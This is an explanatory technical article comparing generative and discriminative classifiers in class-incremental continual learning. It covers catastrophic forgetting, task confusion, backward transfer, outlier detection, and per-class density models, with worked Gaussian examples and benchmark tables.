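# Generative and discriminative classifiers in continual learning: forgetting, outlier detection and accuracy

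## Two kinds of classifier and the problem of learning classes in sequence

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a recording of muscle activity, to one of several classes. Machine learning builds classifiers from labelled examples in two broad ways. A discriminative classifier learns which label goes with an input. A generative classifier learns what the inputs of each class look like, then picks the class whose model best accounts for the input. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trace the generative approach back at least to Ronald Fisher's discriminant analysis of 1936, and note that classification with neural networks has mostly been discriminative since 2012.

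Comparisons of generative and discriminative classifiers usually assume that examples of every class are available together. In continual learning, the data instead arrives in a sequence, and the program has to learn from new data without forgetting what it learned earlier. Neural networks are bad at this, and the generative approach has attracted new interest partly because it seems to avoid the worst of the forgetting.

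### What each kind learns

Write x for an input and y for a class. A discriminative classifier models p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input. How common or how strange the input itself is plays no part in the model. A generative classifier models the joint distribution of inputs and labels, usually in two factors:

p(x,y) = p(x|y) p(y)

Here p(y) is the frequency of class y, and p(x|y) is the class-conditional likelihood, the density that the model of class y assigns to x. (For continuous inputs a density is probability per unit of length or volume, so it can exceed one.) To get from these factors to a label, the classifier applies Bayes' rule:

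p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

The denominator p(x) is the sum of p(x|y) p(y) over all classes. It is the same for every class, so the predicted label is the y with the largest p(x|y) p(y). The denominator also measures how well the known classes together account for the input, and a discriminative classifier has no counterpart to it. A density model is any model that assigns inputs a density, or an estimate of one.

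The two kinds also differ in what their training rewards. Discriminative training looks for the parameters that maximise the sum of log p(y|x) over the training examples, while generative training maximises the sum of log p(x,y). Because p(x,y) = p(y|x) p(x), the two objectives stand in a simple relation:

log p(x,y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x)

So the generative objective contains the discriminative one and adds a second term, which rewards the model for fitting the inputs whether or not that helps to separate the classes. A model that cannot do both perfectly may separate the classes less well in order to fit the inputs better. This is the basis of an old objection by the statistician Vladimir Vapnik, which Ng and Jordan quote in their 2001 comparison, *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, that one should "never solve a more general problem as an intermediate step".

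The generative objective also splits into log p(x|y) + log p(y). If each class has its own parameters, an example of one class doesn't affect the density model of another, so the density models can be fitted at different times. p(y|x) can't be split this way because the probabilities of all the labels must add up to one, so raising one lowers the rest.

### An example with two Gaussians

A small case makes the difference concrete. Let the input be a single number. Inputs of class A follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0, those of class B a Gaussian with mean 4, both with variance 1, and the two classes are equally frequent. A generative classifier estimates the two means and the variance from examples and compares the densities. Taking the logarithm of the ratio of the two posterior probabilities, the log-odds, the priors and p(x) cancel, and so do the constants in front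 of the Gaussians:

log [p(B|x) / p(A|x)] = −(x − 4)²/2 + x²/2 = 4x − 8

The boundary is at x = 2, halfway between the means, where the log-odds are zero. The classifier assigns inputs below it to A and inputs above it to B. At x = 3 the log-odds are 4, which makes B about 98% probable. Even this ideal classifier misclassifies about 2.3% of the inputs from each class, because the bell curves overlap.

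Logistic regression, the simplest discriminative classifier, can arrive at the same rule without any of these densities. It assumes that the log-odds are a straight line, wx + b, and adjusts w and b to maximise log p(y|x) on the examples. With enough examples, w settles near 4 and b near −8. In lecture notes for a Georgia Tech course, Bloch, Davenport and Romberg (2024) derive the general formulas that connect the two approaches. In one dimension, with equal priors, w is the difference of the means divided by the variance, and b is half the difference of the squared means divided by the variance, so here w = 4/1 and b = (0 − 16)/2. Ng and Jordan use the term "Generative-Discriminative pair" for two classifiers related in this way, which share a family of models but have different training objectives.

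Different pairs of Gaussians can give the same log-odds. Two Gaussians with means 1 and 3 and variance 1/2, for example, also give exactly 4x − 8. The line alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the inputs of class B cluster around 4 or around 3, or how widely they scatter. Drawing the boundary between A and B doesn't require this information, but it matters when a class C arrives after the examples of A and B are gone, or when an input belongs to no class at all.

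### Forgetting and the three scenarios

A neural network trained only on new data tends to lose quickly what it learned from earlier data, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Researchers at first expected milder forgetting, according to the review *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024). Hinton and colleagues conjectured in 1986 that the many small parameter changes made for a new task would largely cancel out in their effect on old tasks. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, and Ratcliff in 1990, showed that they do not, even after a little training on the new data. The same network can learn both sets of data when the examples are mixed together, so the forgetting is not due to a lack of capacity.

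That observation is why joint training, in which the network trains on all classes at once, is the usual upper reference for a sequential learner. It also motivates replay, the most widely used remedy, which mixes examples of old classes into the training on new ones. These examples are either real ones from a memory buffer or artificial ones from a generative model (generative replay). Generative replay is easy to confuse with generative classification because both involve a model of the inputs. In generative replay, however, that model only supplies training examples, and a discriminative classifier makes the decision.

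How much a network forgets depends heavily on what it must do at test time. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three scenarios and illustrates them with split MNIST, a standard toy problem. MNIST is a collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. Split MNIST divides the ten digits into five tasks of two digits each, such as 0 and 1, then 2 and 3. Each task is a batch of classes that arrive together, and once the next task starts, the examples from earlier tasks are no longer available.

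In task-incremental learning, the program is told at test time which task an image comes from and only has to choose between the two digits in that task. In domain-incremental learning, it is not told the task, but the possible answers are the same for every task. With the digits in their natural order, it classifies each digit as even or odd. In class-incremental learning, it has to identify which of the ten digits is shown, also without being told the task. The accuracies below come from the 2022 comparison by van de Ven and colleagues, who ran each experiment twenty times with an ordinary discriminative network.

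| Scenario | Question at test time | Trained in sequence, no remedy | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | Which of these two digits? | 84.3% | 99.7% |
| Domain-incremental | First or second digit of its pair, whichever pair that is? | 60.1% | 98.6% |
| Class-incremental | Which of the ten digits? | 19.9% | 98.2% |

Joint training shows that the questions are nearly equal in difficulty, so the trouble comes from learning the digits in sequence. In the class-incremental case, the network scores almost exactly what it would if it recognised the last two digits perfectly and missed the other eight.

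Class-incremental learning is much harder than learning with the task label given. With the label, a learner can avoid forgetting entirely by keeping a separate small network for each task and using the right one, which reaches 99.6% on split MNIST. Without it, the learner must both tell the classes within a task apart and work out which task an input belongs to. Adel (2025), in *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning*, illustrates the second problem with a first task of separating 1 from 2 and a later task of separating 7 from 8. Neither task is difficult, but the learner must now also separate 1 from 7, which people themselves mix up, and it has never seen those two digits together.

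Protecting old knowledge does not solve this by itself. Elastic weight consolidation, a method that discourages changes to the parameters that mattered for earlier tasks, scores 99.1% on split MNIST in the task-incremental scenario but only 20.6% in the class-incremental one, barely better than no remedy. A network could keep its rule for telling 0 from 1, learn a good rule for telling 2 from 3, and still have no rule for telling 1 from 2. This failure is called task confusion. Van de Ven and colleagues think there may be only two ways to get the missing comparison. Replay brings the classes together during training, while learning a separate template for each class lets the program compare them when it makes the decision. A generative classifier takes the second approach, with p(x|y) as the template.

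### Measuring forgetting and detection

Average accuracy over all tasks is the obvious measure of a sequential learner, but it hides how the result came about. A network that knows only the newer of two tasks and one that never got beyond the older can both average 50%. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, therefore introduced backward transfer, the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks after the later ones. Let a(t,i) be the accuracy on task i after training on task t, with T tasks in all. Then

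BWT = [1/(T − 1)] × Σ [a(T,i) − a(i,i)], summed over i = 1, …, T − 1

A value of −0.9 means that accuracy on the earlier tasks has dropped by 90 percentage points on average. The value can be positive if learning a later task improves accuracy on an earlier one. Researchers usually interpret large negative values as forgetting.

That reading needs some care in the class-incremental scenario, because the number of possible answers grows. Suppose the two-Gaussian classifier learned A and B as its first task, and then learns a class C with mean 8 and the same variance. This adds a boundary at x = 6, and the classifier now assigns the 2.3% of B's inputs above it to C. Accuracy on the first task falls from 97.7% to 96.6%, a backward transfer of about −0.011. The models of A and B are unchanged, so the drop comes entirely from adding C as a possible answer.

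The same effect appears in real data. Yoneda, Kanoga and Furui (2026), in *Generative versus Discriminative Approaches for Class-Incremental Learning of EMG Signals*, compared eight methods on four sets of muscle recordings, with two new hand or arm motions in each task. A network with no protection against forgetting had backward transfer between −0.98 and −0.79. Their own generative classifier stores a separate distribution for each motion and never changes it, yet its backward transfer was still slightly negative, between −0.08 and −0.03. Joint training, which uses all the old data, also had slightly negative backward transfer on two of the four datasets. A drop of 0.05 may therefore only reflect the growing number of motions to choose from, whereas a drop of 0.9 is clear evidence of forgetting.

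Outlier detection requires another measure. An outlier, or out-of-distribution input, belongs to none of the classes learned so far. A detector scores how strange each input is, and its performance is usually summarized by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a random outlier scores higher than a random familiar input. If two familiar inputs score 0.1 and 0.4 and two outliers score 0.3 and 0.9, the outlier scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. Guessing gives 50%. Computing the AUROC doesn't require a threshold above which an input counts as an outlier, which makes detectors easy to compare, but a user who wants to act on the scores still has to choose one.

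### A density model for images

A single bell curve can't describe photographs, so most generative classifiers for images need a more flexible density model. They often use a variational autoencoder (VAE), which is a pair of neural networks. The first, the decoder, turns a short list of hidden numbers z into a distribution over inputs, p(x|z), where z follows a simple prior p(z), usually a standard Gaussian. The density of an input x is the average of p(x|z) over all z drawn from the prior, but this integral is too hard to compute exactly for a network of useful size. The second network, the encoder, therefore gives, for each x, a distribution q(z|x) over the hidden numbers likely to have produced it. Training maximises the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which is the average of log p(x|z) under q(z|x), minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of mismatch) between q(z|x) and p(z). The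 first term rewards accurate reconstruction of the input, and the second keeps q(z|x) close to the prior. The ELBO never exceeds the model's true log p(x), but it can be closer to it for one class than for another, which could change which class scores highest. In *Class-Incremental Learning with Generative Classifiers*, van de Ven, Li and Tolias (2021) trained one VAE per class and estimated each likelihood more closely by importance sampling, which draws several z from the encoder and averages p(x|z) p(z) / q(z|x).

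### Three claims

Advocates of generative classifiers in continual learning claim that these classifiers forget less than discriminative ones. On split MNIST, the generative classifier in the 2022 comparison reached 93.8% in the class-incremental scenario, against 19.9% for a discriminative network with no measures to prevent forgetting. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) goes furthest, arguing that new classes cause no catastrophic forgetting because class-conditional likelihoods can be learned independently. But in its test on ten ImageNet classes, a single discriminative model was trained on two tasks in turn, while each task got its own generative model. The generative setup therefore differed both in modelling densities and in keeping separate parameters for each task, and the result doesn't show which of these protects the old classes.

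Generative classifiers are also said to be better at detecting outliers. The probabilities p(y|x) of a discriminative classifier add up to one over the classes it knows, so it cannot assign any probability to "none of these". A generative classifier also provides p(x), which should be low for unfamiliar inputs. Van de Ven and colleagues point out in their 2024 review that working out which task an input belongs to is closely related to outlier detection, so this ability would also help with learning classes in sequence. Whether density models of complicated inputs do give low values to unfamiliar ones has to be tested empirically.

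The last claim is that generative classifiers are less accurate. The 93.8% on split MNIST is below the 98.2% that a discriminative network achieves with joint training, and Ng and Jordan proved a version of this disadvantage for simple models with unlimited data. But it doesn't hold for every model and dataset. Li and colleagues trained modern generative classifiers on all classes at once, and on familiar kinds of test data these beat every discriminative method they tried on three of five datasets. On satellite images, the generative classifier scored 62.8%, against 52.1% for the best discriminative method. It did worst by comparison on online comments, where it scored 79.8% against 90.6%.

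## Why a discriminative classifier fails on classes it no longer sees

An ordinary network trained on split MNIST one task at a time ends up predicting one of the last two digits for almost every image. This is because, during the last task, training minimises the loss only on that task's data, where the correct answer is always one of those two digits.

### What the loss does to old classes

The last layer of a discriminative network gives each class k a score s_k, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

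p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss −log p_y, where y is the correct class. In terms of the scores this is −s_y + log Σ_j exp(s_j), and its derivative with respect to the score of class k is

∂L/∂s_k = p_k − 1[y = k]

Here 1[y = k] equals one for the correct class and zero for the others. Gradient descent moves each score against its derivative, so every example raises the score of its own class and lowers the score of each other class in proportion to the probability the network gave it.

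Suppose a network has learned two classes and now receives only examples of a third. For one example, it outputs the probabilities (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), so the derivatives of the loss with respect to the scores are (0.5, 0.4, −0.9). If one step subtracts these amounts from the scores, the probabilities become about (0.37, 0.33, 0.30), and after another step (0.23, 0.22, 0.55). The derivatives shrink but never change sign. The loss approaches zero only as the network learns to answer "third class" every time. With two new classes, the network also learns to tell them apart, but every example still lowers the scores of the old classes.

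When all the classes arrive together, examples of classes 1 and 2 raise those scores again. Averaged over the training data, the derivative for class k is the network's average p_k minus the share of examples that belong to k, so it is zero when the two are equal. For a class that no longer arrives, the share is zero, so its score keeps falling as long as the network gives it any probability.

A discriminative classifier that learns to give old classes zero probability has learned p(y|x) correctly for the new data. By Bayes' rule, p(y|x) is proportional to p(x|y) p(y), and p(y) is zero for every old class in the new data, so p(y|x) is also zero for those classes on any input that occurs there. These probabilities become wrong only at test time, when the old classes return. A generative classifier keeps p(y) as a separate factor, which the user can reset without changing p(x|y), whereas a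 discriminative network mixes the class frequencies into the same weights as everything else.

The damage also reaches the hidden layers. The score of class k is usually s_k = w_k·h + b_k, where h is the list of features that the hidden layers compute and w_k holds the output weights of class k. The derivative of the loss with respect to w_k is (p_k − 1[y = k]) h, so training on class 3 moves w_1 and w_2 away from the features of class 3. Old inputs that share some of those features then get lower scores for classes 1 and 2 too. The derivative with respect to h is Σ_k (p_k − 1[y = k]) w_k. Backpropagation uses it to change the hidden layers so that new inputs produce features closer to w_3 and further from w_1 and w_2. These changes also alter the features of old inputs, but no term in the loss depends on those features.

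Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, traced this effect on CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small photographs in 100 classes, split into ten tasks. The average feature vectors of the current classes span a subspace that the output layer uses to tell those classes apart. Shortly after each change of task, the averages of the old classes lost nearly all of their component in that subspace, and from then on they resembled the averages of classes the network had never seen. Some information survives outside the subspace, so a new linear classifier trained on the features (a linear probe) can often separate the old classes much better than the network's own output layer can. Weight decay, which routinely shrinks the weights during training, can gradually erase this remaining information.

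### Forgetting and task confusion

Lower scores and overwritten features are both forms of forgetting, but task confusion can occur even when the network loses nothing it has learned. *Regularization Shortcomings for Continual Learning* (Lesort, Stoian and Filliat, 2019) gives an example with four points in the plane and a linear classifier, which scores a point by taking its dot product with each class's weight vector. The first task contains one point of class 0 and one of class 1, which the weights (−1, 0) and (1, 0) separate. Those weights stay fixed while the second task adds a point of class 2 and one of class 3, which the weights (1, 2) and (−1, 3) separate. The following table gives all sixteen scores.

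| Point and true class | Score for 0 | Score for 1 | Score for 2 | Score for 3 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1), class 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 4 | class 3 |
| (1, 1), class 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | class 2 |
| (0, −2), class 2 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −6 | classes 0 and 1 |
| (−3, −2), class 3 | 3 | −3 | −7 | −3 | class 0 |

The classifier labels every point correctly when it chooses only between the classes in that point's task, but when it chooses among all four classes, it assigns every point to the wrong task. It has forgotten nothing, since no old weight has changed. The errors occur because training never compared the scores of one task with those of the other.

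In real networks the two faults, forgetting and confusion between old and new classes, occur together, and recent work has begun to measure them separately. Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, trained a network on the digits 0 to 4 and then on 5 to 9, with one output layer for all ten, and tested it on new images of the old digits. With no remedy, the network got 29.8% right when it had to choose among the five old digits, where guessing gives 20%. When all ten were allowed, it assigned every old image to a new digit. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) prevented most of the forgetting, raising accuracy among the old digits to 84.4%, but it prevented almost none of the confusion, since 98.7% of the old images were still assigned to new digits when all ten were allowed.

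Another way to separate the two is to run the same method with and without the task label, as in the earlier comparison on split MNIST. The table below gives this comparison for harder images. The results for Tiny ImageNet (200 classes of photographs) come from *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (de Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues, 2026), and those for CIFAR-100 come from the survey *Class-incremental learning* (Masana, Liu and colleagues, 2020). Learning without Forgetting (LwF) keeps the network's outputs for the old classes, measured on new images, close to what they were before the new task.

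| Data | Method | Task known | Task unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | No remedy | 38.3% | 10.1% |
| | EWC | 56.7% | 13.1% |
| | LwF | 76.6% | 30.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | No remedy | 28.0% | 3.8% |
| | EWC | 34.2% | 4.6% |
| | Joint training | 82.0% | 60.0% |

On split MNIST, EWC failed only when the label was missing. On these harder images, the unprotected network does badly even with the label, so forgetting alone is a serious problem. Part of the difference between the two columns comes from having more classes to choose from, and the joint-training row gives a rough idea of how much.

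*Make Domain Shift a Catastrophic Forgetting Alleviator in Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) reports a similar mixture. It compares ordinary task sequences with sequences where the kind of image changes between tasks. In the ordinary sequences, the network was worse at identifying the right task. It was also less accurate within the first task when it used only that task's part of the output layer.

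A high share of errors in the wrong task can be weak evidence of interference between tasks. On CIFAR-100 with ten tasks, 90 of the 99 wrong answers to any image belong to other tasks, so errors spread evenly over the wrong classes would fall in the wrong task 90.9% of the time, even in a network trained on everything at once. *DRDN* (2026) reports a share of 90.4% for DyTox, an earlier transformer model, and concludes that interference between tasks is the dominant failure. The 78.3% for the paper's own model is more informative, since it is clearly below the 90.9% baseline.

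### Splitting the loss into pairs of classes

Khademi Nori and Kim (2024), in *Task Confusion and Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Learning*, formalize the distinction by treating a classifier with N classes as N(N − 1)/2 binary classifiers, one for each pair of classes, and writing its loss as a sum of pairwise losses. In their example, one task has cats and dogs and the next has rabbits and ducks, which makes six pairs.

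The pairwise losses can be arranged in a matrix with the classes grouped by task. The diagonal blocks contain the pairs within a task, cat–dog and rabbit–duck. The off-diagonal blocks contain the four pairs that cross tasks, such as cat–rabbit. Cross-task pairs make up a larger share of the total as tasks are added. Split MNIST has 5 pairs within tasks and 40 between them.

By their definition, a discriminative class-incremental learner minimises the loss on the diagonal blocks one after another. Catastrophic forgetting then occurs when the loss on an earlier diagonal block rises while the learner works on a later one. Task confusion occurs because the learner never minimises the loss on the off-diagonal blocks.

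The Infeasibility Theorem shows that a learner that forgets nothing, and so minimises the sum of all the diagonal blocks, does not minimise the whole loss if that sum and the whole loss are "incompatible" (roughly, if they have different minimisers). A generative model's loss splits by class instead of by pair, so it has no off-diagonal blocks. A generative learner that minimises every diagonal block without forgetting therefore minimises the whole loss, which is the Feasibility Theorem.

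Khademi Nori and Kim trained a convolutional network in five tasks on CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset similar to CIFAR-100. EWC largely preserved accuracy on earlier tasks when they supplied the task label, but when they withheld it, accuracy fell about as far as it did without EWC. In their main benchmark, the final class-incremental accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 18.8% with EWC and 18.7% without it.

### How far the theorems reach

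The Infeasibility Theorem assumes most of what it concludes, because having different minimisers is part of the definition of incompatibility. Everything therefore depends on whether the diagonal blocks and the whole loss really do have different minimisers. With the formula that Khademi Nori and Kim give for the pairwise loss, they don't. Their loss for the pair cat–dog is the ordinary N-way loss on all cats and dogs, divided by N − 1. Writing L_cat for the N-way loss on the cats, and so on, the diagonal blocks in the four-animal example add up to

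(L_cat + L_dog)/3 + (L_rabbit + L_duck)/3 = (1/3) × the whole loss

For tasks of C classes each, the diagonal is always (C − 1)/(N − 1) of the whole. A fixed fraction of a function has the same minimisers as the function, so the theorem's premise is never true and the theorem, as stated, never applies. This is because the N-way loss on a cat already includes the scores for rabbit and duck.

The idea behind the theorem still holds if the loss for each pair depends only on the scores of those two classes, although these pairwise losses no longer add up exactly to the N-way loss, so the matrix identity is lost. Adding 10 to the scores for rabbit and duck on every input doesn't change the cat–dog and rabbit–duck comparisons, or therefore the diagonal blocks, but the classifier now classifies almost every cat as a rabbit or a duck. Training within tasks leaves this offset undetermined, along with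 everything else that distinguishes cats from rabbits. In contrast, each density p(x|y) must integrate to one over all inputs, so a model cannot raise the density of rabbits everywhere at once. This common scale makes it meaningful to compare densities fitted at different times.

Even in its repaired form, the argument applies only to learners that minimise just the current task's losses. It does not apply to replay, or to closed-form regression on frozen features, which keeps the information needed to compare old classes with new ones in running sums. Khademi Nori and Kim present the argument as showing a limit of discriminative modelling, but it shows only a limit of training on the current task's losses alone.

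The Feasibility Theorem makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the learner does not forget, though a generative model whose classes share a network may well forget. It also assumes that the learner fits every density optimally, but "optimally" refers to the generative loss, not accuracy. A model of limited flexibility can reach its lowest possible loss and still misjudge which of two classes is more likely. An empty block in the loss matrix does not prevent errors between tasks. In Khademi Nori and Kim's benchmark, a generative classifier scored 56.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 82.1% for joint training.

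They also hypothesise that, with T tasks, a learner that deals only with forgetting cannot exceed an accuracy of 100/T%, which is what a network scores if it classifies one task's images perfectly and gets all the others wrong. They acknowledge exceptions that they cannot explain in Masana and colleagues' survey, the source of the CIFAR-100 rows in the table above. With ten tasks the ceiling would be 10%, but EWC reaches 13.1% and LwF 30.2%, both without stored images.

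One likely reason is that Masana and colleagues compute the softmax over only the new classes and don't change the output weights of old classes, so new examples no longer directly lower the old scores. For a network with no other remedy, this change raised the final accuracy from 7.9% to 10.1%. De Haan and colleagues report a larger exception. Their discriminative learner stores no examples but reaches 51.4% on split MNIST, where 100/T% would be 20%, so that figure describes a common outcome and not a bound.

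### What the usual remedies repair

Regularisation protects old weights by adding a penalty to the loss for changing them. In EWC, the penalty is proportional to Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ_i*)², where θ_i* is the value of weight i after the old task and F_i estimates how sensitive the old loss is to that weight. This reduces forgetting within tasks but does little to prevent confusion. De Haan and colleagues explain why by splitting the gradient on a new example into a part that helps to learn the new classes and a part that suppresses the outputs of the old ones. The suppression varies from example to example, but the penalty's gradient is the same for every example at any given setting of the weights, so at best it offsets the average suppression.

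A more accurate penalty does not help much either. On two tasks of split MNIST, de Haan and colleagues replaced EWC's F_i, which treat each weight separately, with the full matrix of interactions between weights. The loss over all classes fell at first and then rose again. Their own method, Equilibrium Fisher Control, produced the 51.4% by applying a protective signal to the network's activity for each example before any weight changes. It is slow because the network must settle into equilibrium at every step. A replay method with 200 stored images did better, at 71.1%.

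Hidekel and Raviv penalise changes in the network's outputs instead of its weights. They store a few old inputs with their outputs, and resist later changes in the directions where old outputs are most vulnerable. In their test with two groups of digits, 93.5% of the old images were classified correctly and none was classified as a new digit. The test contained only old images, so it did not measure how often new digits were mistaken for old ones. Over the usual five tasks the method scored 77.9%, against 19.8% for EWC. Since it needs old inputs, it is closer to replay than to EWC.

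A discriminative classifier can fail on old classes even when its old parameters don't change. Masana and colleagues froze the hidden layers after the first of ten CIFAR-100 tasks, and froze the output weights of each class once its task was over. The scores for old classes could not change after that, but the final accuracy was 14.4%. Some of this failure occurred because the hidden layers were trained on only ten classes. But *Resolving Task Confusion in Dynamic Expansion Architectures for Class Incremental Learning* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) found that networks that grow with each task also confuse classes from different tasks and are still biased towards the latest ones.

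Bias correction adjusts for an offset between tasks, such as 10 added to the scores for both rabbit and duck. Some methods learn a scale and a shift for the new classes' scores from a small set of held-out examples, and others retrain briefly on equal numbers of examples from every class. Masana and colleagues compared five such methods on CIFAR-100, split into five tasks, with 2,000 stored images. The methods reached between 43.5% and 47.6% accuracy, against 40.9% for plain training with the same stored images. The two most accurate methods still favoured recent classes, while methods that removed more of the bias scored lower, so bias cannot be the only thing limiting accuracy. When the tasks were six very different collections, from flowers to aircraft, correction brought no clear advantage. Shifting the scores cannot supply features the classifier lacks, such as one that distinguishes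 a cat from a rabbit.

Replay puts old and new classes into the same loss, so the network gets some training in telling apart classes from different tasks. A small memory limits this training. If the network trains on 500 images of each new class and 20 of each old one, it learns that a new class is 25 times as frequent, and the bias returns in a milder form. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that even small memories kept the features of old classes separable, but the output layer needed far larger memories to classify them correctly. This difference disappeared only when nearly all the old data was available. Their explanation is that training squeezes the features of the few stored images in each class almost to a single point. Many boundaries separate these points perfectly, but most of those boundaries misclassify part of the real class, which is more spread out.

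With replay, little of the remaining shortfall in accuracy may be forgetting. Soutif-Cormerais, Masana and colleagues (2021), in *On the importance of cross-task features for class-incremental learning*, introduced a measure of forgetting that excludes the accuracy lost because the network has more classes to choose from. After each task, they test the network on all the classes from the first k tasks together and allow only those classes as answers. On CIFAR-100 with ten tasks and 20 stored images per class, forgetting was 28.8 percentage points by the usual measure and 0.4 by theirs. Accuracy was still only 40.6%, compared with 66.8% with all the old images in memory.

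They also trained a version in which the hidden layers learned only from comparing classes within each task, and the output layer alone compared classes across tasks. It scored 34.8% with 20 images per class and 56.6% with all of them, so more old data added almost 22 points. With full data, letting the hidden layers compare classes across tasks added about 10 points. Khademi Nori and Kim cite this study to support the view that task confusion causes most of the drop in accuracy. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues themselves conclude that forgetting is not the main cause, and suspect that much of the rest of the drop occurs because the network makes too little use of what it learns in one task when learning another.

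## Training a separate density model for each class

The most direct way to protect old classes from new training is to give each class its own parameters. This is hard for a discriminative network, which learns a class by contrasting it with others, but a density model needs only examples of the class it describes. When a new class arrives, the learner fits a new density model to that class's examples and leaves the existing models unchanged. It otherwise updates only the class frequencies, p(y), which it can count or assume to be equal.

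The classifier compares old and new classes only at test time, when it applies Bayes' rule. Van de Ven calls this the key advantage of the approach in a project description on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects. In their 2021 paper, van de Ven and colleagues make the same point by describing density learning as a task-incremental problem in which each class is a separate task. The label of a training example shows which model to train, so the learner can use a separate network for each class. The order of the classes then makes no difference, and they can arrive singly, in pairs or mixed together.

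### What a new class changes

A new class can lower the accuracy on old classes even if it shares no parameters with them. In the earlier Gaussian example, adding a class C with mean 8 to A (mean 0) and B (mean 4) lowered accuracy on the first task. The whole loss falls on B. The log-odds between C and B are

log [p(C|x) / p(B|x)] = −(x − 8)²/2 + (x − 4)²/2 = 4x − 24

so the classifier now recognises only those inputs of B that lie between 2 and 6, which is 95.4% of them instead of 97.7%. Accuracy on A does not change.

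A classifier that learned all three classes together from the same examples would have the same boundaries. Its average accuracy, 97.0%, is the best any classifier can reach on these classes, because their curves overlap. Accuracy on B would fall further if C were more similar to B. If C had mean 6, the boundary between B and C would be at 5 and accuracy on B would fall to 81.9%. Backward transfer for the first task, A and B, would then be −0.08, even though the classifier had forgotten nothing.

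One way to distinguish this effect from forgetting is to allow only the old classes as answers, as Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues do. Accuracy on B then returns to 97.7%, whereas a network that had overwritten what it had learned about A and B would still confuse them. Another way is to compare the sequentially trained model with the same model trained on all classes at once.

Results on muscle recordings show that backward transfer can be misleading on its own. The generative classifier of Yoneda and colleagues describes each motion by a Gaussian whose variance is itself random, which makes extreme values more likely than under an ordinary Gaussian. On their dataset with 16 motions, this classifier had a backward transfer of −0.08, while a discriminative network with replay had −0.03. The replay network seems to forget less, but the generative classifier's old parameters cannot change,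 so its accuracy on old motions drops only because new motions add more possible answers. A network that keeps training can also improve on old classes, which hides part of this effect. Joint training had a backward transfer of +0.06 on the same data.

*TRACE* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case. It classifies sensor recordings with one small network per class, and each network stays fixed once its class has been learned. On GrabMyo, another collection of muscle recordings, with 16 classes, accuracy on old classes still fell by an average of 7.2 percentage points as new ones arrived, compared with 95.7 points for generative replay.

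### Text classifiers that learn one class at a time

An early test of separate neural density models came from DeepMind. Yogatama, Dyer and colleagues (2017), in *Generative and Discriminative Text Classification with Recurrent Neural Networks*, built both kinds of classifier from LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text word by word and update a list of hidden numbers as they go. The discriminative version averages these numbers over the document and computes the label probabilities from the average. The generative version is a language model that predicts each word from the label and the words before it. The likelihood of a document with words x_1 to x_T is the product of these predictions:

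p(x|y) = p(x_1|y) × p(x_2|x_1, y) × … × p(x_T|x_1, …, x_{T−1}, y)

The generative classifier has two versions. In one, each class has its own LSTM. In the other, all classes share an LSTM, and each class has only its own label vector and a set of biases that make particular words more or less likely. The table gives the accuracy of all three classifiers when trained on every class together and on one class at a time.

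| Data (classes) | Discriminative, together | Separate generative, together | Shared generative, together | Discriminative, in sequence | Separate generative, in sequence | Shared generative, in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (4) | 92.1% | 90.7% | 90.6% | 40.5% | 90.7% | 90.2% |
| Yelp, positive or negative (2) | 92.6% | 90.0% | 88.2% | 57.2% | 90.0% | 86.4% |
| Yelp, star ratings (5) | 59.6% | 51.9% | 52.7% | 20.0% | 52.7% | 51.4% |
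| DBpedia (14) | 98.7% | 94.8% | 95.4% | 8.3% | 94.8% | 95.7% |
| Yahoo (10) | 73.7% | 70.5% | 69.3% | 10.0% | 70.5% | 68.5% |

When each class has its own LSTM, training on the classes in sequence is the same procedure as training on them together, so the accuracies should be identical. The published accuracies are identical except on the Yelp star ratings, where they differ by 0.8 points for no stated reason. The discriminative classifier, trained in sequence, did no better than guessing on the star ratings and Yahoo, and hardly better on DBpedia, because it had learned to predict the newest class every time.

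Learning one class at a time is unusually hard for a discriminative classifier, because all the current examples have the same label and there is nothing to discriminate. Yogatama and colleagues tuned the learning rate and tried freezing parts of the network, without success, but they did not test replay or EWC. Later results show that replay is much less accurate when each task has only one class. With 500 stored images from CIFAR-10, plain replay scored 40.6% when classes arrived one at a time and 57.5% when they arrived in pairs (Zając, Tuytelaars and van de Ven, 2023, *Prediction Error-based Classification for Class-Incremental Learning*).

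The separate generative models were stable, but when all classes were available together, they were between 1.4 and 7.7 points less accurate than the discriminative LSTM. They were also slower to train, because a language model has to compute a probability for every word in the vocabulary at each step. Training took about two hours on the smallest dataset and two days on the largest, compared with 20 minutes and six hours for the discriminative model. With only 5 to 1,000 examples per class, however, the shared generative model was more accurate than the discriminative one in almost all cases on five of six datasets.

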